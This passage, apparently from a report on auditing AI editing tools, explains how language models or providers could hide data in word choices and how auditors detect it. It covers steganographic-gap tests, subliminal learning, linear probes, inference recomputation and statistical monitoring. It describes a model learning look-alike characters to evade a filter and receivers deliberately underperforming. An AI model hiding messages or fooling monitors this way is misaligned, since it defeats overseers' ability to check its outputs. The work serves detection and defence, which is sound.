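Dividing Δ by *I*(receiver) gives a normalised gap. When the text helps the receiver and Δ is positive, the normalised gap is the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver gets.

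Suppose an auditor suspects that a tool for polishing cover letters secretly signals to a recruiter's screening program which applicants belong to a trade union. The auditor writes letters for invented applicants, half of them union members, and has the tool polish each letter from an account that records the applicant's membership. The screening program then predicts who is a member, as does a similar program with no connection to the tool. Without the letters, both are right half the time. With them, accuracy rises by 30 percentage points to 80% for the recruiter's program, and by 10 points to 60% for the other. The 10-point rise reflects what the letters reveal openly. The gap between the two rises is 20 points, and the normalised gap is 20/30, or 0.67.

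The auditor doesn't need a baseline for honest edits, and the test can work when *D* is zero. The size of the gap depends on how useful the information is for the task, not on how much of it there is. A single bit indicating union membership could produce a large gap, whereas a long message that doesn't help with the task would produce none.

### Experiments with the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on the written reasoning that language models produce before answering. Current models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning, so the researchers simulated it. In one experiment, the receiver saw a model's reasoning in plain English, while the sentinel saw a version with some words in Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. When the sentinel was the same model as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher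 to 1 when all of them were.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models to keep track of coin flips using codewords. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". The gap was 0.92 when the receiver was the model with four codewords and the sentinel was a model trained without any. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel had been trained with two of the four codewords. The gap was 0.70 when the receiver was the two-codeword model and the sentinel was the model without codewords, and 0.01 when both were copies of the model without codewords.

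Giving the sentinel more time to think reduced the gap, and sentinels that thought longer were more likely to work out the code. A gap therefore depends on the sentinel's ability as well as on the text.

The gap also depends on the task. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so reasoning in cipher still helped the sentinel solve maths problems, and the gap was close to zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being in a test that the researchers had planted in some of the texts.

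The researchers used biased data to train a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. An untrained copy of the model predicted the loan decisions from the summaries as well as the trained one did, with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. A slant that every reader can see will likewise not produce a gap, even if it does harm.

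### When there is no receiver to test

The main limitation for an audit of a writing tool is that the auditor has to test the suspected receiver. In the experiments on reasoning, the model was writing to itself, so the researchers could run it again. The recipient of a message in a published article could be anyone who has the key, and would probably not agree to be tested.

An auditor could use the writing tool's own model as the receiver and ask it, in a new session, to guess facts about the customer from an edited text. This might work if the model had learned a code during training, but not if a separate program held the key.

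A receiver that the auditor can test might still deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues argue that the receiver would find this difficult without knowing the sentinel's ability, since ignoring the text completely would look suspicious. The auditor can make it harder by using several sentinels and keeping their identities secret. But if the auditor chooses the wrong task, or the receiver doesn't act on the message until months later, the test won't detect the message.

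False alarms are also possible, because the gap will be too large if the sentinel is simply a worse reader or the auditor's instructions don't bring out its full ability. A gap that remains with several capable sentinels is better evidence of a code.

### Traits that pass through training data

The receiver could also be a model trained on the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that one model's trait can pass to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student is sometimes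 much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in the open model Gemma 3 4B and traced it to the tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared.

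Nief and colleagues show that the effect is fragile in open models. They trained students on sets of 10,000 lists using LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. For most of the animals that showed an effect, it was strongest at a medium rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

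The effect also depended on the background instructions. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same instructions as training, 12.9% with no instructions, and 19.9% with instructions calling the model ChatGPT.

The paper's title is a little too strong. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA also explains the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

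These experiments used lists of numbers. A lightly edited article consists mostly of the author's words, which would probably weaken the effect further. But the experiments show that reading a text may not reveal what a model will learn from it. An auditor who suspects that a tool's edits pass on a trait could train one copy of a model on them and another copy on a different editor's versions of the same drafts, then ask both copies the same questions. Similar answers would be only weak evidence that the edits are harmless, because a different rank or different instructions might have made the trait appear.

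### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the model can look for the hidden information before it reaches the text. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) tested this in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, using versions of two small open models, Llama and Ministral, that they had trained to take a four-letter secret in the prompt and hide it in the next 32 tokens of output, at one bit per token.

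Comparing the altered models' output with the originals' was not enough to detect the hidden messages, because any extra training changes how a model writes. Most of the altered models still wrote coherently, and the statistical changes were within the range that heavy but innocent training can cause. Westphal and colleagues also calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token with a KL divergence of only 0.038 bits. Their example makes hiding look easier than it is, because it assumes that the token the message needs is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%. A code that divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups would usually need a much less likely token.

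The researchers then used linear probes, simple statistical models that predict something from the numbers inside a neural network. They put 1,000 known secrets into prompts unlike those used in training, and trained probes to recover the secrets from the models' internal activity. Probes that used the code predicted the hidden bits with 95% to 100% accuracy at the last layer of most altered models, compared with about 60% for the originals. Probes trained without the code to recover a numerical representation of the secret also did better on the altered models, but by a smaller margin.

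In a further test, the researchers scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. The probes that didn't need the code still detected traces of the secret. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between their predictions and the true secret was 0.42 to 0.52 for the altered Llama models, compared with about 0.35 for the original. For Ministral with a LoRA add-on, it was about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the original. The method failed on the Ministral models with all weights retrained, which scored slightly lower than the original. Probes for the individual bits detected the alteration in only three of eight cases.

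Inspecting a writing tool this way requires access to its internal activity and an unaltered copy of its model for comparison. The auditor also has to guess what the tool might be leaking, because the probes learn from examples with known secrets. Westphal and colleagues warn that attackers may find training methods that evade probes.

Probes also can't find a secret that never enters the model. A provider could hide a customer's number in the text through the software that picks each token, which is where Claude's watermark acts. The model's weights would then be the same as those of a tool with no hidden number, so the auditor would have to inspect the token-picking software.

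## Limiting an editor's freedom to choose words

An editing tool needs some freedom in its word choices to hide a pattern, even one that no test can detect. Restricting those choices, or checking how the tool's software made them, therefore leaves less room for a hidden pattern.

Cryptographers worked on this idea in the 1980s while studying digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Simmons, who devised the prisoners' problem, showed that a signature could hide a message, and called this a subliminal channel. Many signature schemes use a random number, and a sender can replace it with an encrypted message that looks just as random. A warden who read every letter and checked every signature would notice nothing. In 1988 Yvo Desmedt showed that an active warden could close the channel by altering the signature data on its way to the recipient, so that the sender no longer controls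 it.

A writing tool's free choices resemble those random numbers. A 500-word text with ten evenly balanced two-way choices can hold 10 bits. Four of the choices might concern form (one space or two, a comma before "and", a hyphen or a dash, "organise" or "organize"), two might be between equally good ways to correct a mistake, and four might be matters of taste, such as "big" or "large".

### Standardising characters, spacing and spelling

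A short program can run after the tool and put every text into one standard form. It replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones, deletes zero-width characters, and applies a fixed house style to spaces, dashes, list commas and spelling. Two versions of a text that differ only in these features come out identical, so the features can't carry hidden information. This removes four of the ten choices and leaves 6 bits.

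The program has to be separate from the editing tool, and someone has to settle the house style before the tool sees the draft. A tool that could choose British or American spelling for each document could still hide one bit of information in each.

The program uses almost no resources, but it needs exceptions. Persian text and some emoji need zero-width characters, a Russian name may properly contain Cyrillic letters, and spacing matters in poems and computer code. The program also overrides authors' preferences about commas and dashes.

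Standardising the form of text does not change its wording, and a model can move a hidden pattern from one to the other. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Skaf and colleagues, who trained a small model on reasoning tasks while a filter looked for banned characters. The model learned to use look-alike characters that the filter missed. It also learned to write "times" instead of an asterisk, which standardising characters would not undo.

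### Allowing only necessary corrections

A stricter rule is to let the tool correct mistakes and nothing else. "Big" then stays "big", because it isn't wrong. Asking a model to do this isn't enough. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models told to correct only grammar still moved students' essays in a common direction. A separate program has to enforce the rule:

1. The provider publishes a list of what counts as a mistake, such as a misspelling or a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.
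2. For each change, the tool names the item on the list that justifies it.
3. The checking program confirms that the author's wording contains that mistake, and restores the wording if it doesn't.
4. The program also looks for mistakes that the tool left alone.

Without the last step, the tool could hide information in its choice of which mistakes to correct. If an honest tool misses 5% of mistakes, each decision to correct a mistake or leave it can hold 0.29 bits without changing that rate. A draft with eight mistakes could then hold 2.3 bits.

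Some mistakes have more than one good correction. "She agreed the plan" could become "agreed to the plan" or "agreed with the plan". A fixed rule that always picks the shorter word would sometimes give the wrong meaning, so a provider may prefer to let the tool choose. In the example, the two such corrections leave 2 bits of choice.

The rule also blocks most slants, since changing "said" to "claimed" doesn't correct anything. But it also prevents much of what people use these tools for. Someone writing in a second language may want natural phrasing more than correct commas, and no list of mistakes covers a paragraph that is grammatical but hard to follow.

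### Fixing the random numbers and recomputing edits

A tool that rewrites whole paragraphs must be free to choose words, but an auditor can check how the software made those choices. The software picks each token using random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the seed, the model and the full input can work out which tokens the software should have picked. Comparing them with the actual tokens would expose a customer number added by the token-picking software. Probes inside the model can't find a number added this way.

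Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check of this kind. They were concerned about an attacker who takes over a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights, hidden in ordinary answers. Their scheme has four steps:

1. A secure log records every input, output and seed, with the versions of the model and software.
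2. A separate server takes a random sample that the attacker can't predict.
3. At each position in a sampled answer, it compares the recorded token with the one the seed should have produced.
4. People investigate any large discrepancies.

The checking server reads the finished text and calculates every position at once, which is typically three to five times as efficient as writing the answer again. Checking each position against the recorded text also prevents one mismatch from causing others at later positions.

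An auditor should set the seed, or the rule that generates it, before the tool receives the draft. If the provider could choose the seed, it could try different seeds until one produced the bits it wanted. With ten two-way choices, this would take about 1,024 attempts on average, and the edit would still match its seed perfectly.

Rinberg and colleagues tested open models with up to 30 billion parameters on 500 chat prompts. Even with the seed fixed, small calculation differences left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens, usually two. A 500-word rewrite, or roughly 650 tokens, could then hide about 13 bits, while an unchecked rewrite might hide hundreds. For the largest model, the scheme cut the amount an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the original, so a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm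 rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

The 2% is an average that includes many tokens the model was almost certain about, so a larger share of evenly balanced choices will stay open. If one in ten stays open, the example text has about 1 bit left.

*DiFR*, a companion paper, tests a change that resembles a hidden message. At 1% of positions, the researchers replaced the proper token with one picked at random from the two most likely tokens. A light edit that hid a bit in each of ten choices would affect a similar share of its tokens. The paper's check detected the change in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the check failed when the honest results used for comparison came from several types of hardware. When the auditor's set-up matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes the researchers tried.

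### How many edits to recompute

An auditor needs to recompute only a sample. If a provider tampers with a fraction *p* of its edits, and a check always exposes tampering, the probability that *k* checks catch at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one output in a thousand. The total number of outputs hardly affects this chance. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for those checks in a day, but reproducing the rounding of specialised chips would take at least ten times as many processors.

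Less reliable checks also work if the tampering is common. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a check that exposes an altered answer only 1% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Running this check about 3,000 times would still give a 95% chance of catching a provider that alters a tenth of its answers.

Random sampling protects individuals poorly. If a provider targets a single customer and so tampers with only one edit in a million, an auditor needs about three million perfect checks for a 95% chance of catching it. Rechecking that customer's own edits would take much less work, but the customer would need a reason to ask for it.

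### When the same settings give different words

Recomputation is not simple because the same input often gives different outputs. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. A calculator that keeps three digits turns 100 + 0.4 into 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

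Different types of GPU, the chips that run most language models, add numbers in different orders. The order can also change on one GPU, depending on how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may change with it.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models on three types of Nvidia GPU. The software always chose the most likely token rather than sampling at random. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of maths and science problems produced different text on at least two of the GPU types. Even on a single type, up to 25% of the paired runs differed because the software had grouped the requests differently.

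One model's standard instructions included the date, so runs on different days had different inputs. This alone changed up to 38% of the outputs and looked just like a hardware problem. An auditor therefore needs the complete input, including anything the software adds to the author's draft.

One solution is to make every GPU add numbers in the same order. When Cooper and colleagues did this for the largest part of the calculation, the differences between GPU types disappeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, they affected 0.08% of problems.

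Cankaya's solution is to record the conditions of each run without changing the software. Results matched to the last bit when runs used the same GPU type, software versions, exact weights, division of work between GPUs and number of requests in each batch. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors, although it doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use. Exact matching would remove the freedom of choice that remained for 2% of tokens in the tests by Rinberg and colleagues. As Cankaya points out, a statistical check can limit how much a provider hides in such a margin but can't eliminate it.

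Using one type of GPU throughout also helps. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs matched exactly on two machines with the same type of GPU, while a different type gave slightly different results.

Making the output independent of other customers' requests can slow a service down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab cut the amount of text processed per second by about 61.5%, and that a later version by another team cut it by about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output slowed its whole batch by 56%. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its V4 model, so the slowdown may be shrinking. According to *Vosti* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running language models, now offer modes for repeatable output.

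### What a matching edit proves

If a recomputed edit matches, the declared model and software could have produced it from the recorded input and seed. But the model may still contain a hidden pattern. Suppose someone trained it to write "claimed" instead of "said" about one oil firm. The auditor's copy was trained the same way, so it also writes "claimed", and the edit passes. Rinberg and colleagues likewise say that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

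A match narrows the search because any pattern in the edit must then come from the declared model, its instructions or the declared software, and the auditor can examine each of them.

The auditor also needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't run this check themselves. If the model's output is watermarked, the auditor also needs the watermark key, because the key affects which tokens the software picks.

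### Having another model rephrase the text

A provider or publisher could instead ask an independent model to reword the edited text without changing its meaning. This removes a hidden bit only if the result is the same whichever wording the editing tool chose. For example, the bit is lost if the second model changes both "a big increase" and "a large increase" to "a sharp rise", but not if it keeps whichever adjective it finds.

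In an appendix, Anwar and colleagues tested which codes survive rewording. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and to decide from a summary whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, English applicants always got the loan and Welsh applicants never did. The financial facts alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time, so the model needed to know the applicant's nationality to do better. Each summary conveyed the nationality through one of six codes, and with the code intact the model was always right.

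The researchers then had a language model reword 1,000 summaries for each code, once lightly and once with instructions to disrupt any hidden message. The table shows how often the decision was still right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| How the summary marked nationality | After light rewording | After heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
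| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light rewording destroyed only one code. Heavy rewording weakened all the codes in formatting and word choice. It reduced the receiver's accuracy to 38% for the code that used "employment" or "job", but a receiver who learned to reverse the answers would be right 62% of the time.

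The two codes carried by meaning survived rewording almost intact, as expected if a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewording is therefore a poor defence against a slant. However, the researchers had planted these simple codes themselves, and they reworded the text with the same base model that they had trained to use the codes. An independent model might remove them more effectively, and a code that arose by accident in training might be easier to disrupt.

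Heavy rewording also damaged the content. The researchers had the same base model compare samples of the summaries before and after rewording, and it judged that 16% had lost or changed something important. One reworded summary described annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

The rewording introduced its own bias. In 2,000 summaries with no code, it made precise figures vaguer, which hid reasons for rejecting applicants. A model deciding from the reworded summaries accepted 74% of the applicants it should have accepted, up from 71%, but rejected only 59% of those it should have rejected, down from 67%.

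Rewording a whole text would remove much of the author's own voice. Between 68% and 84% of the two-word sequences in the heavily reworded summaries were new, compared with 27% to 54% after light rewording. Earlier studies found that AI polishing makes different people's writing more alike and personal stories more distant. Rewording only the passages the tool changed would leave most of the author's text unchanged.

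The second model also makes free choices, and its developer could hide a pattern in them. Picking the second model at random from several unrelated developers would make it harder for two companies to agree on a code, but each model's own tendencies would still affect its choices.

In the example text, suppose the second model replaces 70% of the tool's choices with unrelated ones, and the receiver can't tell which were replaced. Each word matches the original choice 65% of the time. It can therefore hold 1 + 0.65 log₂ 0.65 + 0.35 log₂ 0.35, or about 0.07 bits, and the ten choices together can hold about 0.7 bits. This total excludes any message carried by the text's meaning or added by the second model.

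### Combining the measures

A tool that can hide less in each document needs more documents to send the same message. The table shows how many it would need for a nine-digit account number, which takes 30 bits.

| Measures in force | Bits left per document | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| Standard form | 6 | 5 |
| Standard form and necessary corrections only | 2 | 15 |
| The same, plus recomputation | 0.2 | 150 |
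| Recomputation alone | 1 | 30 |
| Rephrasing alone | 0.7 | about 45 |

The figures for recomputation assume that the provider avoids any change a check could expose. They don't apply to a pattern trained into the model, because recomputation would reproduce it. Standard form and the limit on corrections remove choices regardless of where a pattern comes from, but with the three measures other than rephrasing in force, such a model could still hide 2 bits per document.

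Rephrasing doesn't combine well with a limit on corrections, because a second model that rewords the whole text makes hundreds of new choices just to disturb the two that the editor was still allowed.

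## Monitoring a writing tool in everyday use

Many organisations want a tool that can rephrase whole paragraphs, so they won't restrict its word choices much. They can still monitor those choices if someone keeps a record of the edits.

### What writing tools record

An auditor needs the draft the user submitted, every suggestion the tool made, and a record of which ones the user accepted. Ordinary products keep some of this information.

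Version history in Google Docs lets people with editing rights open earlier versions of a document and see who changed what. According to its help pages, Google sometimes merges revisions to save space. The history doesn't include suggested rewrites that a user dismissed, because they never entered the document.

According to Microsoft's documentation for 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and other Office programs, Microsoft stores users' prompts and Copilot's responses, and an organisation's administrators can search them. These records can include text that the user later deleted, but they don't show which words the user kept. To find that out, an auditor would have to compare them with the saved versions of the document.

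Apple's Writing Tools, introduced in 2024, process some requests on the device and send larger ones to Apple's servers. Apple says the servers don't keep the text. Users can export a report of the requests sent to the servers, but nobody has a central record of the edits made on the device.

A chatbot's history may be the most convenient source of before-and-after pairs, because an editing request contains the user's draft and the reply contains the new version. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing-related messages asked the model to edit, critique, translate or otherwise work on the user's own text.

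### How users' choices distort the evidence

Suppose a tool suggests option A 5,000 times and option B 5,000 times, as an honest editor would. Users like A slightly better and accept 60% of the A suggestions but only 50% of the B suggestions. The accepted edits then contain 3,000 As and 2,500 Bs, which gives a z-score of 6.7 against an even split. The users caused the whole surplus of As, but an auditor who saw only the accepted edits would blame the tool.

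Users' choices can also hide a tool's preference for one option. If the tool suggests A 5,500 times and B 4,500 times, and users accept 45% of the As and 55% of the Bs, the accepted edits contain 2,475 of each. But the tool still favours A, and a different group of users might accept more of it.

Users can't filter out a keyed pattern by choosing which suggestions to accept, because they don't know which options match the key. They will accept matches and mismatches about equally often, so rejecting suggestions only shrinks the sample. If they accept 30% of suggestions, the expected z-score falls to about 55% (√0.3) of what it would be if they accepted them all.

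Accepted edits show what reaches readers, but they are a poor guide to any slant in what the tool suggested. Experiments with opinionated assistants found that writers are more likely to notice an edit that pushes against their opinion. They will probably reject the most obvious of these edits and keep the subtle ones, along with many that push their own way. If the provider also trains the tool on accepted suggestions, its edits could gradually come to reflect users' preferences.

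An auditor should test suggestions before users respond to them, and test the accepted text separately to measure the effect on readers. The drafts should be chosen at random, and the sample should include drafts where the user rejected every suggestion and places where the tool made none.

### A score that the auditor can check at any time

An auditor who keeps retesting an honest tool as new documents arrive will eventually see its z-score pass any fixed threshold. A running likelihood ratio avoids this. The auditor can think of it as a series of bets against the tool being honest.

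The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each choice, they multiply it by the probability of that choice if the tool has the suspected pattern, divided by its probability if the tool is honest. After *n* choices the score is

*Sₙ* = *q*(*x*₁)/*p*(*x*₁) × *q*(*x*₂)/*p*(*x*₂) × … × *q*(*xₙ*)/*p*(*xₙ*)

where *q* is the probability under the suspected pattern and *p* is the probability for an honest editor.

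Suppose honest editors pick A 50% of the time and the auditor suspects a tool of picking it 52% of the time. Each A multiplies the score by 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, and each B multiplies it by 0.48/0.50, or 0.96. If the score starts at 1 and the first four choices are A, A, B and A, it moves to 1.04, then 1.082, then 1.038, then 1.080.

With an honest tool, the two results are equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the auditor is playing a fair game. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever having £1,000. An auditor who raises the alarm when the score reaches 1/*a* will therefore accuse an honest tool with probability at most *a*, even if they check after every choice and never stop.

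If the tool really does pick A 52% of the time, the score tends to grow. The natural logarithm of the score rises by an average of

0.52 ln 1.04 + 0.48 ln 0.96 ≈ 0.0008

per choice. With *a* = 0.001, the alarm is at 1,000, whose logarithm is 6.91. Dividing 6.91 by the unrounded average gives about 8,600 choices, or 860 documents with ten choices each.

That number is an average. About half of such tools would trigger the alarm within 7,600 choices, and 95% within 17,500. A test with a fixed sample size and the same false alarm rate would need about 14,000 choices for a 95% chance of detection. The running test usually finishes sooner, and the auditor doesn't have to choose the sample size in advance.

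### Choosing what to bet on

The auditor seldom knows how large a bias to expect. If they bet on 60% and the true figure is 52%, the score will tend to shrink, because the losses from Bs outweigh the gains from As. They can instead split the stake equally among, say, 20 bets covering different sizes and directions of bias. The bet on 52% then starts with 1/20 of the stake and has to grow 20,000-fold to trigger the alarm alone. This takes about 12,400 choices, compared with 8,600 if the whole stake were on 52%.

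A wrong baseline is a more serious problem. If honest editors pick A 51% of the time and the auditor assumes 50%, the average multiplier for an honest tool is slightly above 1, and the false alarm guarantee no longer holds. Half of honest tools would trigger the alarm within about 66,000 choices, and nearly all would eventually. The auditor can restore the guarantee by setting the baseline to the highest rate at which an honest editor might plausibly pick A. Betting on 52% against 51% keeps the false alarm rate below *a* for any honest rate up to 51%, but catching a tool at 52% then takes about 34,500 choices, four times as many as with a 50% baseline.

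The guarantee also fails when choices are correlated. If a tool uses the same word throughout a document, the auditor should bet only on its first appearance. More generally, *p* must be the true probability of each choice given everything before it.

A pattern may also begin long after monitoring starts, for instance when an attacker alters the model. By then the score will have shrunk, typically to around e⁻⁴⁰ after 50,000 honest choices, and a new 52% preference would need nearly 59,000 choices to raise it to 1,000. The auditor can solve this by starting a new score every month and leaving the old ones running. If the score started in month *k* has a threshold of 1,000*k*(*k* + 1), the false alarm rates of all the scores add up to at most one in 1,000, however many months the audit lasts. A score started in month 12 has a threshold of 156,000 and detects a 52% preference after about 14,900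 choices.

### Many customers, many features and rare patterns

A provider monitoring 1,000 customers separately could give each one a score and raise an alarm if any score reached a million. The overall false alarm rate would still be at most one in 1,000. Detecting a 52% preference in one customer's edits would then take about 17,300 choices from that customer, twice as many as before. If the provider tracked 1,000 features for each customer, the threshold would rise to a billion and detection would take about 25,900 choices.

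A slightly better way to combine the scores is to average them and raise the alarm when the average reaches 1,000. An average of fair games is still a fair game, even when the games affect each other, as when two features tend to appear in the same sentence. One customer's score of a million would trigger this alarm, and so would scores of 2,000 for half of the customers. But if the auditor suspects that every customer gets the same pattern, pooling all the choices into one score is much faster.

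Patterns that switch on rarely are harder to catch. Suppose a tool picks A 52% of the time only in documents that mention a particular competitor, and one document in ten does. Over all documents the share of A is 50.2%, and even a bet designed for that share would need about 860,000 choices to detect the pattern. If the auditor guesses the trigger and bets only on documents that mention the competitor, 8,600 relevant choices are enough, and about 8,600 documents in total would supply them. Nobody can guess every trigger, but an organisation can list the subjects and clients it would least like a tool to treat differently.

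### An audit for an organisation with 2,000 users

Suppose an organisation has 2,000 users who each run four documents a week through the tool, and each edited document contains ten two-way choices. The sample sizes and bias sizes below are also assumed. The organisation accepts a 1% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and divides it equally among four statistical tests. Each test therefore has a 1-in-400 chance of a false alarm, so it triggers an alarm when its running score reaches 400.

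The audit needs three sources of evidence. The first is a fixed set of 500 documents about invented people and companies. The auditor resubmits the same 100 every week to detect changes in the tool. Each of the other 400 has two copies that differ only in a name, as in the letters to Harlow and Marsden, and the auditor submits about 30 of these pairs a week. The set lasts a quarter, after which the auditor writes new pairs in case the provider has learned to recognise the old ones.

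The second source is a random 10% of users' real documents, which gives 800 before-and-after pairs a week. A script checks every pair for added look-alike or zero-width characters.

The third source is a group of five reference editors, two people and three AI models from unrelated developers. In this plan, each edits 1,000 drafts before monitoring begins. With ten choices per draft, the auditor can estimate each editor's overall preference to within about one percentage point. A particular word pair that appears in one draft in five would provide only 200 choices per editor, with a margin of error of about seven points, so the auditor needs extra drafts written to include those words often.

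At ten minutes a draft, each human editor would need about 170 hours, so the organisation might have people edit only a subset of the drafts. Models are much cheaper. Thai and colleagues estimate that they spent roughly $530 creating their dataset of about 68,000 human-written, AI-edited and AI-written texts.

The reference editors should change the text about as much as the tool does, since heavier editing can look like a slant. Thai and colleagues tested two ways to measure the amount of editing. One compares embeddings of the whole text before and after editing. The other measures the share of phrases in the edited version that have a close match in the draft. Three people experienced with AI writing judged which text in each of 100 pairs had more AI edits. Agreement among the people and each measure was moderate, at 0.67 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The phrase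 measure ignores deletions, so an auditor who relied on it would miss a tool that slanted articles by cutting supporting evidence.

| Test | Evidence used | Alarm | What it would detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swaps | 30 prepared pairs a week | Score of 400 | A name that shifts every choice by five points, after about 400 pairs |
| Word and punctuation habits | 100 features in 800 real pairs a week | Average score of 400 | A 55% preference where honest editors reach at most 51%, after about 3,500 relevant choices |
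| Slant | 400 drafts on a contested issue each quarter | z-score of 3.4 | A shift of 0.03 in stance, in 72% of quarterly tests |
| Individual users | Counts from every user's documents | Average score of 400 | A 56% preference for one option in one user's edits, after about 1,900 choices |

In the first test, the auditor makes one bet per pair on which copy will contain more of the longer synonyms, ignoring ties, and puts half the stake on each firm. With a five-point shift, the favoured firm would win about 60% of the untied pairs. Detection takes about 400 pairs on average, so many audits would not find the pattern until the second quarter.

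In the second test, detection time depends mostly on how common the feature is. If a preference affects all ten choices in a document, the sample provides 8,000 relevant choices a week, and the auditor might detect it within days. If the tool favours "although" over "though" and that choice comes up in one document in five, the sample provides only 160 a week, and detection takes about 22 weeks. An organisation that wants a faster answer can write documents in which the choice comes up many times instead of waiting for users to produce them.

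The slant test uses the congestion charge example, where the difference between the tool and the reference editors had a standard error of 0.0075. The organisation performs the test four times a year rather than continuously, so each test gets a quarter of the 0.25% false alarm allowance. The auditor should also check that the tool's slant lies outside the range of the reference editors before treating the result as abnormal.

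The last test needs every document because one user's edits contain about 2,080 choices a year, and a sample of a tenth of the documents would include only 208 of those choices. With that sample, a year would be enough on average only if the tool chose one option at least 68% of the time in that user's edits. The figure in the table assumes that the auditor knows which option to count and that honest editors choose it half the time.

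None of the four tests will find a well-made keyed pattern. To find one, the organisation would need the key or repeated submissions designed to expose the pattern.

### After an alarm

An alarm should lead to an investigation that follows steps the organisation wrote down beforehand, because people who have just seen a surprising result are tempted to choose the test that confirms it.

1. The auditor saves the affected drafts, every suggestion, the account settings and the model version, since the provider may update the tool the next day.
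2. The auditor looks for ordinary causes, such as a new letter template, a changed house style or a declared watermark. Claude's watermark can appear anywhere the model is offered, according to Anthropic, so an organisation outside the EU has to consider it as well. The 100 resubmitted documents help to show when the tool changed.
3. The auditor writes down the suspected pattern and tests it once on new documents. For a 55% preference against a 51% baseline, about 3,500 new choices give a 95% chance of confirming it with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000.
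4. If the pattern is confirmed, the auditor changes the account, the topic and the instructions in turn to find out what triggers it.
5. The organisation gives the provider the evidence and asks it to explain the pattern and recompute some of the edits.

Meanwhile, the organisation can limit the tool to necessary corrections in its most sensitive documents. Switching it off for everyone after the first alarm would be an overreaction.

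Suppose one tool in 1,000 has a hidden pattern and the audit detects 80% of them. Out of 1,000 organisations with different tools, about ten would get a false alarm in a year, and on average 0.8 would get a true one, so only about 7% of first alarms would be real. Of the alarms that passed a confirmation test, nearly 99% would be real, but only if the false alarms were due to chance. A mistake in the baseline would affect both tests in the same way, so the confirmation should use a different comparison where possible, such as name swaps or a new group of reference editors.

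### What each auditor can do

The organisation in this example is a business customer. Other auditors have different evidence and can answer different questions.

| Auditor | What they can see | What they are best placed to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Suggestions made on its servers, the model, its software and any keys | Monitor all customers and recompute edits | Outsiders must trust it to report a pattern it added |
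| Business customer | Its own drafts and the versions the tool returned | Test for patterns that affect its own documents | Can't see other customers' edits or the model |
| Outside researcher | Results from test accounts and documents that users donate | Compare several tools and publish the method | Has small samples, and the provider may recognise the accounts |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Compare a provider's records with customers' evidence | Has to know what to ask for |

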